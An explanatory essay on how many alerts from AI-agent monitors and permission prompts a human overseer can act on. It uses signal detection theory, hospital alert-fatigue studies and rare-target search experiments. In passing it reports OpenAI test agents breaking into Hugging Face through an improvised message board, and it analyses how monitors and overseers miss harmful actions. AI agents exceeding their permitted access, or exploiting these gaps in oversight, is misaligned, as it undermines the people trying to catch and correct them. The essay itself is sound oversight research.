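# How many AI-generated alerts one person can reliably act on

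## What counts as an alert acted on, and how one gets lost

Companies that run AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own by issuing commands and editing files) usually keep a person who can stop them. She may have to approve certain commands before they run, or read reports from a monitor, a second program, often an AI model itself, that reviews what the agents did and flags whatever looks suspicious. Most of what reaches her needs no response, but a few items do. Whoever designs her job has to decide how many messages a day she can receive before she starts to leave those few unread, answer them wrongly or forget them.

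The reviewer in this example receives 200 alerts a day, 4 of which require action. She needs 3 minutes to read an alert carefully and has 6 hours a day for reviewing. These figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, and real loads can be lower or higher. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor OpenAI runs over its own coding agents produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts for human review in five months, from tens of millions of sessions. That is about seven a day, shared among members of its safety and security teams, and many came from tests OpenAI had staged. Developers who approve an agent's commands one at a time have far more to review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cites "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day for users of the company's coding agent.

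We can't work out how many alerts she can handle in a day from the capacity of her working memory, the small store that holds information in mind while a person uses it. It has room for only a handful of items, but she needs to keep just one alert's details in mind for three minutes while she decides, and the rest of the 200 wait in a list on her screen. Her memory comes under strain when she can't settle an alert on the spot, for example because it only makes sense next to one from this morning, or because the action has to wait until a colleague is back. How often that happens depends on the alerts and on her tools.

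### The terms

An alert, then, is any warning, report, flagged action or approval request that a system puts before a person. The overseer is the person who must decide whether it calls for action and see that the action happens. An alert is actionable if the right response is something other than dismissing it or approving it unchanged. All the rest are false alarms, which is a slightly unfair name for a routine permission request, since nothing has malfunctioned. (Psychologists also use "false alarm" for the observer's own mistake of acting on a harmless signal. That is a different thing: a harmless alert uses up three minutes even when she handles it perfectly.)

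A miss is an actionable alert that the person received but did not act on by a set deadline. Without a deadline, no alert would ever count as a miss. *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues) tracked electronic alerts about abnormal scans in US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics and allowed four weeks for findings that were not life-threatening. An alert that an AI agent is about to delete a database might have a deadline of a few seconds.

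Prevalence is the share of the alerts shown to the overseer that are actionable, here 4 in 200, or 2%. Engineers who build alerting systems call the same number the system's positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are correct, and use it to measure how well the system performs. When they lower a system's threshold to catch more, actionable alerts usually become a smaller share of the overseer's queue.

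The two numbers differ if something filters the alerts before they reach the overseer, or if she and the engineer count different things as correct. The second problem is common in medicine, where researchers have studied alerts for longest. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) checked 382 medication warnings from the emergency department of a Seoul hospital against the patients' records. Only 28 of the warnings suited the patient's condition, so the figure that matters to the doctor is 7.3%. The software applied fixed rules about dose, age and kidney function, and an engineer who checked only whether the rules had fired as written could have counted close to 100% of the warnings as correct.

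Prevalence is the share of alerts that flag an action that needs stopping, which differs from the share of all the agents' actions that need stopping. Suppose the agents took 100,000 actions that day, 5 of which needed stopping, and the system flagged 200 actions, including 4 of those 5. Only 1 in 20,000 actions needed stopping, but 1 in 50 alerts flagged such an action, so the prevalence was 2%. The escalation rate, the share of actions that the system sends to a person, was 0.2%.

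### Where an alert gets lost

The fifth harmful action in that example never reached the overseer. She could not have caught it, so it does not count as her miss, but the harm is the same. Powell, Sittig and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, reviewed 88 internal Department of Veterans Affairs investigations of late diagnoses in which computer systems had played a part. In 15 of them, the system had failed to generate a notification. One clinician had set the software to report only abnormal results, but one laboratory test had no cut-off on file for "abnormal", so a bad result produced no notification.

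Something similar happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when agents under internal testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The tests lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI uses for released products. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks one of the missing safeguards, a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, would probably have flagged the behaviour. IT Brief UK reports OpenAI's claim that, when used on its coding agents, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. That is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison would miss any event that neither the monitor nor any employee noticed.

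The overseer can lose an alert the system has shown by never reading it. In the scan study by Singh and colleagues, nobody had opened 217 of 1,196 alerts (18.1%) after two weeks, although a radiologist had marked every one of them as needing action. A heavy load of alerts can plausibly cause this. Powell and colleagues describe a clinician covering for an absent colleague who received more than 200 notifications in one day and missed an abnormal result among them. It is unclear from their account whether the clinician skipped that notification or skimmed it.

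She can also read an alert and reach the wrong verdict. On June 27, 2026, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), staff on call traced the activity to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided that the evaluation could continue. In a later report quoted by IANS, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". That statement does not name the June 27 alert and was made in hindsight, but "misjudged" seems the right label for that alert.

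It can be hard to tell an unread alert from a misjudged one. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia, who described not noticing alerts, recognising them by a title or colour without reading further, and clicking them away by habit. A workable convention is to count an alert as read if the overseer opened it and looked at its content, however briefly, so an alert that was skimmed and wrongly dismissed counts as misjudged.

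Finally, she can judge an alert correctly and then forget to act on it. In six of the investigations that Powell and colleagues examined, the notification disappeared from the screen as soon as the clinician opened it, so clinicians who were interrupted at that moment lost track of the result. Forgetting is hard to prove from records. When Singh and colleagues telephoned clinicians about 92 scan results that had gone four weeks without follow-up, half of the cases received the appropriate action within a week. The calls may have reminded clinicians who had forgotten, but they could also have led others to reconsider results they had misjudged. Seven of the clinicians said that the follow-up was somebody else's job.

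### Multiplying the losses

Since an alert has to survive each step to reach the next, the shares multiply:

share acted on = share read × share of those judged rightly × share of those carried out

Suppose an overseer reads 60% of the actionable alerts, judges half of those correctly, and carries out 90% of what she correctly decides to do. Out of 100 actionable alerts, she leaves 40 unread, misjudges 30, forgets to act on 3, and gives 27 the response they needed (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27). If the alerting system flags only 80% of harmful events, about 22% of all harmful events get that response (0.8 × 0.27).

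This breakdown is mainly useful for choosing what to fix. A perfect reminder system would raise this overseer's total from 27 to 30. Time to read everything would raise it to 45, and flawless judgement of the alerts she reads would raise it to 54. These comparisons assume that the other two shares stay the same, which is doubtful. If she reads all 100 alerts in the hours she used to spend on 60, she has less time for each and may well judge a smaller share of them correctly. The middle share also depends on both how well she can tell an actionable alert from a harmless one (her sensitivity) and how much evidence she wants before she acts (her criterion).

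The formula assumes that an unread alert is lost for good, which is often false in a hospital. In the study by Singh and colleagues, 81.9% of the alerts were opened, but about 92% of the abnormal scans had timely follow-up. Timely follow-up was missing for 7.3% of opened alerts and 9.7% of unopened ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Doctors evidently learned of the results in other ways. For 74 alerts that trainees left unopened, the patient's file still showed a response. The trainee had acted on the scan in 34 of those cases, and another clinician had in the other 40. An overseer who is the only person looking at an agent's action has no other way to learn of a problem, so the formula holds for her as written.

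The same figures are a warning against treating "opened" as "dealt with". About 71 of the 92 lapses concerned alerts that somebody had opened.

### Why an approval rate is not a miss rate

Organisations seldom record misses, but they do log clicks. From these they can compute an override rate (the share of warnings that people dismissed) or an approval rate (the share of requests that they let through). A high rate can result from either negligence or correct decisions. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests from its coding agent. It takes this as a sign that many click by reflex, while granting that most requests are probably safe. If 97% of the requests were harmless, a reviewer who made no mistakes would also approve 97%.

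Take 1,000 requests of which 30 are dangerous. A reviewer who rejects those 30 and nothing else has an approval rate of 97% and no misses. One who rejects 30 harmless requests and waves through all 30 dangerous ones also has an approval rate of 97%, and has missed everything. More generally, if p is the prevalence, m the share of actionable requests that she approves, and f the share of harmless requests that she rejects, then

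approval rate = p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

With p at 3% and the approval rate at 97%, m is about 32 times f. At that approval rate, she misses no dangerous requests if she rejects no harmless ones, but misses all of them if she rejects just 3.1% of the harmless ones. The approval rate does set a minimum miss rate when the share of requests that are dangerous is higher than the share she rejects. If 10% of requests were dangerous and she rejected only 3% of all requests, she would have missed at least 70% of the dangerous ones.

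*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of medication alerts. Expert reviewers in those studies judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. In one of the studies, by Nanji and colleagues, doctors overrode 77.4% of drug allergy alerts and 78.0% of kidney function alerts. The reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides.

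The Seoul study allows both rates to be worked out from the same alerts:

| | Overridden | Not overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning suited the patient | 15 | 13 | 28 |
| Warning did not suit the patient | 340 | 14 | 354 |
| Total | 355 | 27 | 382 |

Doctors overrode 355 of 382 warnings (92.9%), but Park and colleagues found 340 of those overrides justified. The miss rate, which uses only the top row, is high, as doctors overrode 15 of the 28 warnings that deserved action (54%). The override rate would have been the same if they had heeded 27 of those 28 and missed only one. The 54% is uncertain because it rests on only 28 cases, drawn from kinds of warning that doctors at this hospital often overrode, and because the reviewers agreed only moderately about which warnings were relevant.

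Logs can also be wrong about whether someone acted on an alert. Park and colleagues examined 182 warnings that the hospital's computer had recorded as heeded because the doctor had withdrawn the prescription. For at least 155 of them, a doctor issued the same prescription to the same patient within 48 hours. Response speed is also an unreliable sign of whether a doctor considered an alert, since some of the doctors Newton and colleagues interviewed said that an alert they had dismissed quickly had still made them think.

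Measuring a miss rate is slow because someone has to determine the right response to each alert. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, had records of nearly 1.6 million alerts to primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders about recommended care and under 1% of the drug warnings. The researchers could not review so many alerts by hand to separate the informative ones from the rest, so they used repetition of an alert for the same patient as a rough proxy for low value.

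## How the rarity of actionable alerts raises misses

If the overseer has time to read all 200 alerts carefully and never forgets a decision, she can miss an actionable alert only by wrongly dismissing it. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people decide on uncertain evidence, predicts how often that will happen. When actionable alerts are rare and a needless action does as much harm as a miss, the theory predicts that an overseer who makes the best possible use of what she reads will dismiss most of the actionable ones.

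### Evidence, sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory treats a reviewer's suspicion after reading an alert as an amount of evidence on a single scale. A deleted temporary file would score low, and a password copied to an outside server would score high. The scores of harmless and actionable alerts overlap, because some harmless actions look odd and some harmful ones look routine. In the simplest version of the theory, both sets of scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for harmless alerts and d' for actionable ones.

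The distance d' is her sensitivity. At d' = 0 the curves coincide and she can only guess. The running example assumes d' = 2. At that sensitivity, if she saw one actionable and one harmless alert side by side, she would pick out the actionable one 92% of the time.

Alerts come singly, though, so she needs a cut-off. She acts on every alert whose evidence exceeds her criterion, x, and dismisses the rest. An actionable alert that scores above x is a hit, and one that scores below it is misjudged. When a harmless alert scores above x, she makes a false alarm of her own and takes a needless action. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, then

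share of actionable alerts misjudged = Φ(x − d')

share of harmless alerts acted on = 1 − Φ(x)

With a higher x, a reviewer misjudges more actionable alerts but takes fewer needless actions, and a lower x does the reverse. Only a larger d' reduces both. Researchers who have measured the shares of misses and needless actions can use the formulas to calculate x and d'. From the miss rate alone, they can't tell whether a reviewer is reluctant to act (high x) or has trouble telling actionable alerts from the rest (low d').

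### Where the best criterion lies

The best criterion is the one that costs least on average. At that point, acting and dismissing are equally expensive. Dismissing an alert risks the cost of a miss, weighted by the chance that the alert is actionable. Acting on it risks the cost of a needless action, weighted by the chance that it is harmless. Those chances depend on the prevalence, p, and on how high each bell curve stands at that amount of evidence. She should therefore act when the height of the actionable curve, divided by the height of the harmless one, exceeds

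B = [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a needless action / cost of a miss]

For two bell curves of equal width, the ratio of heights at x is e raised to the power d'x − d'²/2. Setting this equal to B and taking logarithms gives

x = d'/2 + ln(B)/d'

The first case assumes that missing an actionable alert is as bad as acting on a harmless one. If half of the alerts are actionable, B is 1, ln(B) is 0 and x is 1. She misjudges Φ(−1), or 16%, of the actionable alerts and acts on 16% of the harmless ones. At the example's prevalence of 2%, B is 49, ln(B) is 3.89 and x rises to 2.95. Although she can tell the two kinds of alert apart as well as before, she now misjudges 83% of the actionable alerts and acts on fewer than 0.2% of the harmless ones.

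When actionable alerts are this rare and a miss is as bad as a needless action, this is the best she can do, even though it looks like negligence. She makes about 3.6 mistakes a day, nearly all of them misses. If she kept the criterion at 1, she would make about 32, nearly all of them needless actions. If she dismissed all 200 alerts without reading them, she would make 4, so reading them carefully prevents only about 0.4 mistakes a day.

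In most oversight, a miss is worse than a needless action. If it is 49 times as bad, the two factors in B cancel out, x returns to 1, and she again misjudges 16% of the actionable alerts. She also acts on about 16% of the harmless ones, or some 31 a day. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, x falls to −0.5, and she misjudges under 1% of the actionable alerts but acts on 69% of the harmless ones. Whether that is tolerable depends on what acting involves, since pausing an agent while a colleague checks it is far less disruptive than killing a week-long job.

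The formula shows what she should do if she weighs the costs correctly, but people may not weigh them correctly. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reported that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned more than common ones. But when reward and prevalence favored different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect.

### Why the number of alerts drops out

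The formula includes the prevalence of actionable alerts but not the total number of alerts. If the queue doubled to 400 and the actionable alerts doubled to 8, an ideal overseer who weighed misses and false alarms equally would still misjudge 83% of the actionable alerts. If the 200 extra alerts were all harmless, prevalence would fall to 1% and she would misjudge 90%. If an engineer removed 160 harmless alerts a day from the original 200, leaving 40 of which 4 were actionable, she would misjudge 54%.

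This theory sets no maximum number of alerts. It predicts how often alerts are misjudged from prevalence, sensitivity and the consequences of errors, and in it a long queue does harm only by lowering the share of alerts that are actionable. A heavy load may well add to that harm by leaving her less time per alert, or by eroding her trust in a system that keeps raising false alarms.

The 54% is probably too optimistic, because it depends on d' staying at 2. A filter usually removes the alerts that are easiest to recognise as harmless. The 36 harmless alerts it leaves would look more like the actionable ones, so her sensitivity on that shorter list would be lower. Anyone who chooses the system's threshold by prevalence alone would miss this drop in sensitivity.

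### People do miss rare things more often

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in crowded artificial images that imitated X-rayed luggage, with overlapping, see-through objects. When the share of images containing a tool fell from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Wolfe's later review, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016), gives the low rate as 2%, with 2,000 searches at that rate and a few hundred at 50%. It adds that false alarms fell as misses rose, as they would if the volunteers had applied a stricter criterion. Psychologists call the rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

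Student volunteers have little at stake, so a test of professionals at work is more telling. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to a large hospital's routine screening over nine months. They added them slowly enough that the share of scans showing cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a planted case. Each case went to one radiologist. Nine months later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a three-hour laboratory session, where half of the scans showed cancer.

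The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. They flagged 20% of the healthy scans in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Fifteen cancers went unnoticed in the clinic. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of these, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader, so the missed cancers were visible to people with the same training.

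The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. A needless recall in the laboratory frightened no patient and used up no appointment, so radiologists had less reason to avoid flagging a doubtful scan there. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated with what they took to be real patients, which would have produced fewer misses in the clinic. That is a fair point about effort, but it doesn't address the different consequences of a recall. The formula multiplies prevalence and the relative harm of misses and needless recalls together in B, and this experiment can't separate them.

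*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between visual search at medium prevalence (40–60%) and at low prevalence (1–30%, mostly 2–5%). People's criterion for reporting a target was 1.80 standard deviations stricter at low prevalence (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their sensitivity hardly differed (0.13, with an interval that included zero). This matches the theory's assumption that x moves while d' stays fixed. The shift was not reliably smaller in professional searchers than in novices.

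The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when weak results stay unpublished. The team also could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the about 140 eligible comparisons it found.

People may miss a kind of target more often when that kind is rare, even if targets overall are more common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare items may also have been harder to recognise. Still, an overseer whose alerts are 2% actionable overall could face some kinds of harmful action only once in several months, and 2% would be too high a prevalence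 to use in the formula for those kinds.

### How far people shift

The ideal overseer moves her criterion all the way to the optimal point. Suppose, for simplicity, that a real one moves hers in the right direction but only half as far, so that ln(B)/2 replaces ln(B) in the formula. In the running example, with both kinds of error weighted equally, her criterion would be 1.97. She would miss 49% of the actionable alerts and act on 2.4% of the harmless ones.

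The pooled 1.80 can't be used to check this assumption, because it measures the shift against the spread between participants, while the formula measures it against the spread of the evidence. The mammography figures allow a rough check. Solving the formula for ln(B) gives d' × (x − d'/2), the value that would make an observed criterion ideal. By that calculation, the radiologists' ln(B) rose by about 0.7 between the laboratory and the clinic, about a sixth of the 4.6 it should have risen when prevalence fell from 50% to 1%. The same calculation puts their sensitivity at 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic, though with only 50 cancers that drop may be noise.

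A second check comes from people who label images for AI companies. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 290 workers on DiagnosUs, where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The workers decided whether pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, which are cancerous. When 20% of the pictures showed blasts, the workers missed about 35–40% of them and wrongly flagged about 10–15% of the healthy cells. The midpoints of those ranges give a sensitivity of about 1.5 and an ln(B) of about 0.6, a little under half of the ideal 1.4 for people rewarded for accuracy. Other values within the ranges give anything from a third to nearly 60% of the ideal.

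| Share of the ideal shift | Criterion | Actionable alerts misjudged | Harmless alerts acted on | Misjudged per day (of 4) | Needless actions per day (of 196) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 16% | 16% | 0.6 | 31 |
| One sixth | 1.32 | 25% | 9% | 1.0 | 18 |
| Half | 1.97 | 49% | 2.4% | 2.0 | 5 |
| All | 2.95 | 83% | 0.2% | 3.3 | 0.3 |

The table applies these shares to the example, with d' = 2 and misses and false alarms weighted equally. Both checks use averages over many people, which can hide large differences between reviewers. Half the ideal shift is a defensible guess, though perhaps pessimistic for experts.

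Sensitivity (d') matters as much as the size of the shift. With half the ideal shift, an overseer with a d' of 1.5 would miss 71% of actionable alerts, and one with a d' of 3 would miss 20%. A monitor that explains clearly why it flagged an action could therefore reduce an overseer's misses more than a modest change in prevalence would.

Correcting the incomplete shift can make people miss more cancers. Epping and colleagues did something like this with workers who gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. They used images with known answers to adjust each worker's probabilities to match the truth. Individual misses rose to 58%, while false alarms fell to about 3%. The adjustment brought the workers' answers closer to those of an ideal observer who treats both mistakes as equally bad. Such an observer, with a sensitivity of 1.5, would also miss 58% at that prevalence.

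Adding reviewers doesn't always help either. The same researchers re-examined an earlier experiment in which students missed 51.1% of the blasts when blasts made up 10% of the cells. When they took the majority verdict of seven students, the miss rate went up. This can happen when each reviewer misses more than half the blasts. With three reviewers, for example, if each is right with probability q, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), which is smaller than q whenever q is below one half. Letting any single reviewer raise the alarm would avoid this problem but lead to more needless actions.

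### What the overseer believes about rarity

An overseer can adjust to prevalence only if she has some idea of what it is. In laboratory studies, participants often learn it from feedback after every image on whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that such feedback increased the criterion shift by 0.97 standard deviations, though the interval was wide, from 0.08 to 1.86. They suggest that a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers makes people more aware of how rare targets are. Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore overstate the effect for workplaces where feedback is scarce.

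Without feedback, the effect can disappear or even reverse. In the classification studies that Caruso and colleagues review, people who sorted items one at a time without feedback counted more borderline cases as members of a category once true members became rare.

The experiment in *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these to an alert queue. An AI model passed the galaxy images it was unsure about to people, who classified 150 of them as smooth or not smooth. For some of the 226 participants, 90% of the images belonged to one class, and for others the classes were balanced. Participants received no feedback and no warning that the classes might be uneven. Rarity improved detection, with participants correctly classifying smooth galaxies 79% of the time when they were rare, 72% when the classes were balanced and 62% when smooth galaxies were the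 large majority. The researchers suspect that people grew uneasy after a long run of identical answers and switched, but they describe the analysis behind this as exploratory.

That result is compatible with the low-prevalence effect. The students who missed half of the blasts received no feedback either, but the experimenters told them the proportion before every block. The galaxy participants had no such information and may have expected a roughly even split. If so, the criterion depends on how rare people believe targets are, and feedback is one way they learn this. The DiagnosUs experiment, in which workers received feedback on a third of the images, supports this interpretation. When the researchers raised the share of blasts among those images from 20% to 50%, workers missed fewer blasts in the remaining images, where the share stayed at 20%, but they also raised more false alarms.

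An overseer in her first week may resemble the galaxy participants and treat too many harmless alerts as actionable. But after some months of dismissing 98% of what she reads, she knows the rate about as well as if someone had told her. An annoyed engineer will probably tell her when she acts on a harmless alert, but she may not learn for weeks, if ever, that she dismissed an actionable one. This uneven feedback probably raises her criterion, but these experiments did not test it.

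### Giving up the search too early

People can miss a target because a stricter criterion leads them to dismiss something suspicious, or because they stop looking before they reach it. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that as targets became rarer, people used a stricter criterion and declared images empty sooner. Their sensitivity and the time they took to report a target that was present did not change. The researchers concluded that prevalence affects both how much evidence people demand before calling an item a target and how long they are willing to search before quitting.

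People can find more targets by using a looser criterion or by searching for longer, but only the looser criterion should also produce more false alarms, so false alarms help to tell the two apart. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, had 141 students look for a letter T among shapes resembling an L, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays. At 10%, the students who took longest over empty displays were also the most accurate, with a correlation of 0.79. Those with a larger visual working memory tended to find more targets without raising more false alarms. Both findings suggest that early quitting accounts for a large part of the misses in that task, although a correlation can't prove it.

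Other researchers disagree about how much early quitting contributes to misses. For moving displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects it as the explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's attention drifted as they searched at 10% or 50% prevalence, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. An overseer whose mind wanders may look at the important detail without noticing it, and neither a lower criterion nor a longer search would fix that.

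The causes call for different remedies, and most of those tried have failed. Peltier and Becker recount seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, which included forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. It also raised false alarms, so it probably loosened the criterion without changing sensitivity. Test alerts might work similarly, although *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

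### From pictures to written alerts

All of these experiments used pictures. The criterion shift is the finding most likely to hold for written alerts, because it doesn't depend on searching a scene. It appears when people classify a single cell in the middle of a picture, and Caruso and colleagues cite work from the 1960s that found it when people listened for an unusual sound. An overseer deciding whether an agent's command is dangerous also chooses between two answers, one of which is nearly always right.

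Early quitting should cause more misses when alerts are long. A request to run one short command leaves nothing to search, but if a monitor's report links to 2,000 lines of an agent's activity, the reviewer may close it before she gets to the line that matters. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, separate missed targets that a screener never looked at from those she looked at but failed to identify. A record of which parts of the log the reviewer opened would give a cruder version of the same distinction.

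Much of what makes luggage hard to screen has no counterpart in text. Screeners look at overlapping see-through objects in artificial colours, often with only about six seconds per bag. The exact miss rates don't transfer because they depend on sensitivity, and sensitivity measured on X-ray images can't be applied to log files.

In easy laboratory searches, some misses happen because people who have pressed "absent" hundreds of times press it again even after seeing the target. Letting people correct their last answer removed the low-prevalence effect in one well-known experiment, but Peltier and Becker report that later studies did not reproduce this. An overseer who presses "approve" all day could make the same slip, and if the command runs immediately, she can't take the approval back.

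Finally, the participants in these experiments had to answer yes or no. An overseer often has a third option, which is to look further by opening another file or asking the engineer what the agent was supposed to be doing. A needless check does much less harm than needlessly stopping the agent, so the formula gives a low B for looking further, and she should do it even on quite weak evidence. Whether she has time for these extra checks depends on how much of her six hours they take.

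## How false alarms and repetition change the response to true alerts

So far, the overseer has judged each alert on its content. But she also knows which system sent it, and after months in which 196 of every 200 alerts required no action from her, she has formed an opinion of that system that affects whether she opens the next alert and how carefully she reads it.

A person may respond less to a true alert for two reasons. She may distrust the alerts because she has learned that they are usually wrong. Or she may have habituated, which means she responds less because the same signal keeps arriving without consequence. Making the alerts more accurate should reduce distrust, even if just as many arrive. Showing her fewer repeats or changing how the alert looks should reduce habituation, even if accuracy stays the same.

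### Responding as often as the alerts are true

In 1984 the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz called the loss of response after false alarms the cry-wolf effect. Bliss and colleagues later found that most people in an experiment responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true, a pattern known as probability matching. Schuler (2024) reports in *Navigating Imperfect Automation* that just under 10% of the participants took an all-or-nothing approach instead, ignoring every alarm from a system that was right 25% of the time or answering every alarm from one that was right 75% of the time.

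Matching is a poor policy for someone who can't check the alarms and only wants to be right as often as possible. If 70% of alarms are true and she answers a random 70% of them, she is right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). She would be right 70% of the time if she answered all of them.

Schuler pooled 22 studies in which people did one task by hand while an imperfect system helped them with another. When the share of alarms that were true rose by 10 percentage points, the share that people acted on without checking rose by about 7. It would have risen by 10 if people had matched their response rate exactly to the share of true alarms. Averages like this can mislead about individuals, however. If 60% of alarms are true, and six people in ten always respond while the other four never do, the group's average response rate is 60% even though no individual responds at that rate.

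In experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014), which Schuler describes, volunteers ran a simulated chemical plant with alarms that were true between 10% and 90% of the time. When they couldn't check an alarm, most volunteers either followed at least 90% of the alarms or ignored at least 90%. They ignored alarms this consistently only when half or fewer were true.

When Manzey and colleagues let volunteers look at the underlying data, the volunteers ignored far fewer alarms, even when checking took more effort. But volunteers started to ignore alarms again when their other task became harder. An overseer can usually check an alert by opening the agent's log, so distrust may do little damage when she has enough time. In the running example she doesn't, because 200 careful readings would take ten hours and she has six.

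How many actionable alerts she catches depends heavily on whether she chooses which alerts to act on before or after reading them. Suppose she acts on 4 alerts a day because she has learned that about 4 are actionable. If she picked them at random, she would catch one actionable alert every 12 or 13 days. If she could read all 200 and picked the 4 with the strongest evidence that action was needed, then at a sensitivity of 2 she would catch 1.6 actionable alerts a day and take 2.4 needless actions. She would still miss 60% of the actionable alerts, somewhat more than the 49% she would miss by shifting her criterion half as far as the ideal.

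People may also keep distrusting an alert system after it improves. Schuler describes an experiment by Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) in which people classified ships with an aid whose accuracy changed partway through. They slowly used the aid more when its accuracy rose from 55% to 95%, but they cut back by a larger amount when it fell from 95% to 55%. An engineer who halves the false alarms should therefore probably wait some weeks before concluding that the overseer's behaviour hasn't changed.

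### Acting on alerts and relaxing without them

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguished two ways of depending on an alerting system. Compliance is acting when the system raises an alert, and reliance is not acting when it raises none, assuming all is well. An overseer can do a lot of one and little of the other. For example, she might dismiss most of the monitor's alerts but never check an action it didn't flag.

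In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance, and events the system misses should reduce reliance. Dixon and colleagues (2007) tested this with two systems that were each right 60% of the time. One system's errors were all false alarms, and the other's were all misses. Schuler reports that the system with misses reduced reliance, as expected, but the system with false alarms reduced both. People using the false-alarm system also did worse at their other task, keeping a moving marker on target, than people with no alerting system. Schuler credits Rice with one explanation, that people notice false alarms more easily than misses.

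People may be more sensitive to unreliable silences than to unreliable alarms, depending on how the change in reliability is measured. In an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010), people followed roughly 25% fewer alarms without checking when the share of alarms that were true fell from 90% to 70%. Reliance dropped by the same amount when the share of silences that were safe fell by only five percentage points, from 98% to 93%. But the relative increases in errors were similar. The share of alarms that were wrong tripled, from 10% to 30%, and the share of silences that were wrong rose three and a half times, from 2% to 7%. If people respond to the relative increase in errors, they were about equally sensitive to both.

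Relying too much on alerts also leads people to miss problems that the system did not flag. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) showed 152 volunteers without medical training 300 mammograms each, 30 of which contained a cancer. A simulated computer aid flagged 20 of the cancers and 90 healthy images. The volunteers missed more of the cancers that the aid did not flag. The pattern reversed in one of the four versions of the experiment, where the aid used the wording "Cancer Likely" and left unflagged images blank, and the researchers could not say why.

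The extra misses don't prove that the aid made people careless. About 18% of the flagged images contained a cancer (20 of 110), compared with 5% of the unflagged ones (10 of 190), so even an ideal observer would want more evidence before reporting a cancer in an unflagged image. Patterson and Kunar found that volunteers used a much stricter criterion for unflagged images, with no reliable difference in sensitivity, which fits this explanation. Their experiment also had no group without an aid. Earlier experiments that they cite did have one, and people missed more cancers when an aid failed to mark them than when they had no aid.

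The experiments also compared message designs. The gap in miss rates between flagged and unflagged cancers was wider when every image carried a message, with unflagged images labeled "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely", than when unflagged images carried none. The design with the fewest misses overall displayed "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the rest. False alarms did not differ between designs. A monitor that labels thousands of agent actions "no problem found" might similarly discourage the overseer from looking at them, although these experiments did not test people reading logs.

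How much this matters depends on whether anyone expects her to check actions the monitor didn't flag. In the running example, the monitor leaves 99,800 actions unflagged, one of which is harmful. It is sensible for her to assume an unflagged action is safe, since she could search them for years without finding the harmful one.

### Is a poor aid worse than none?

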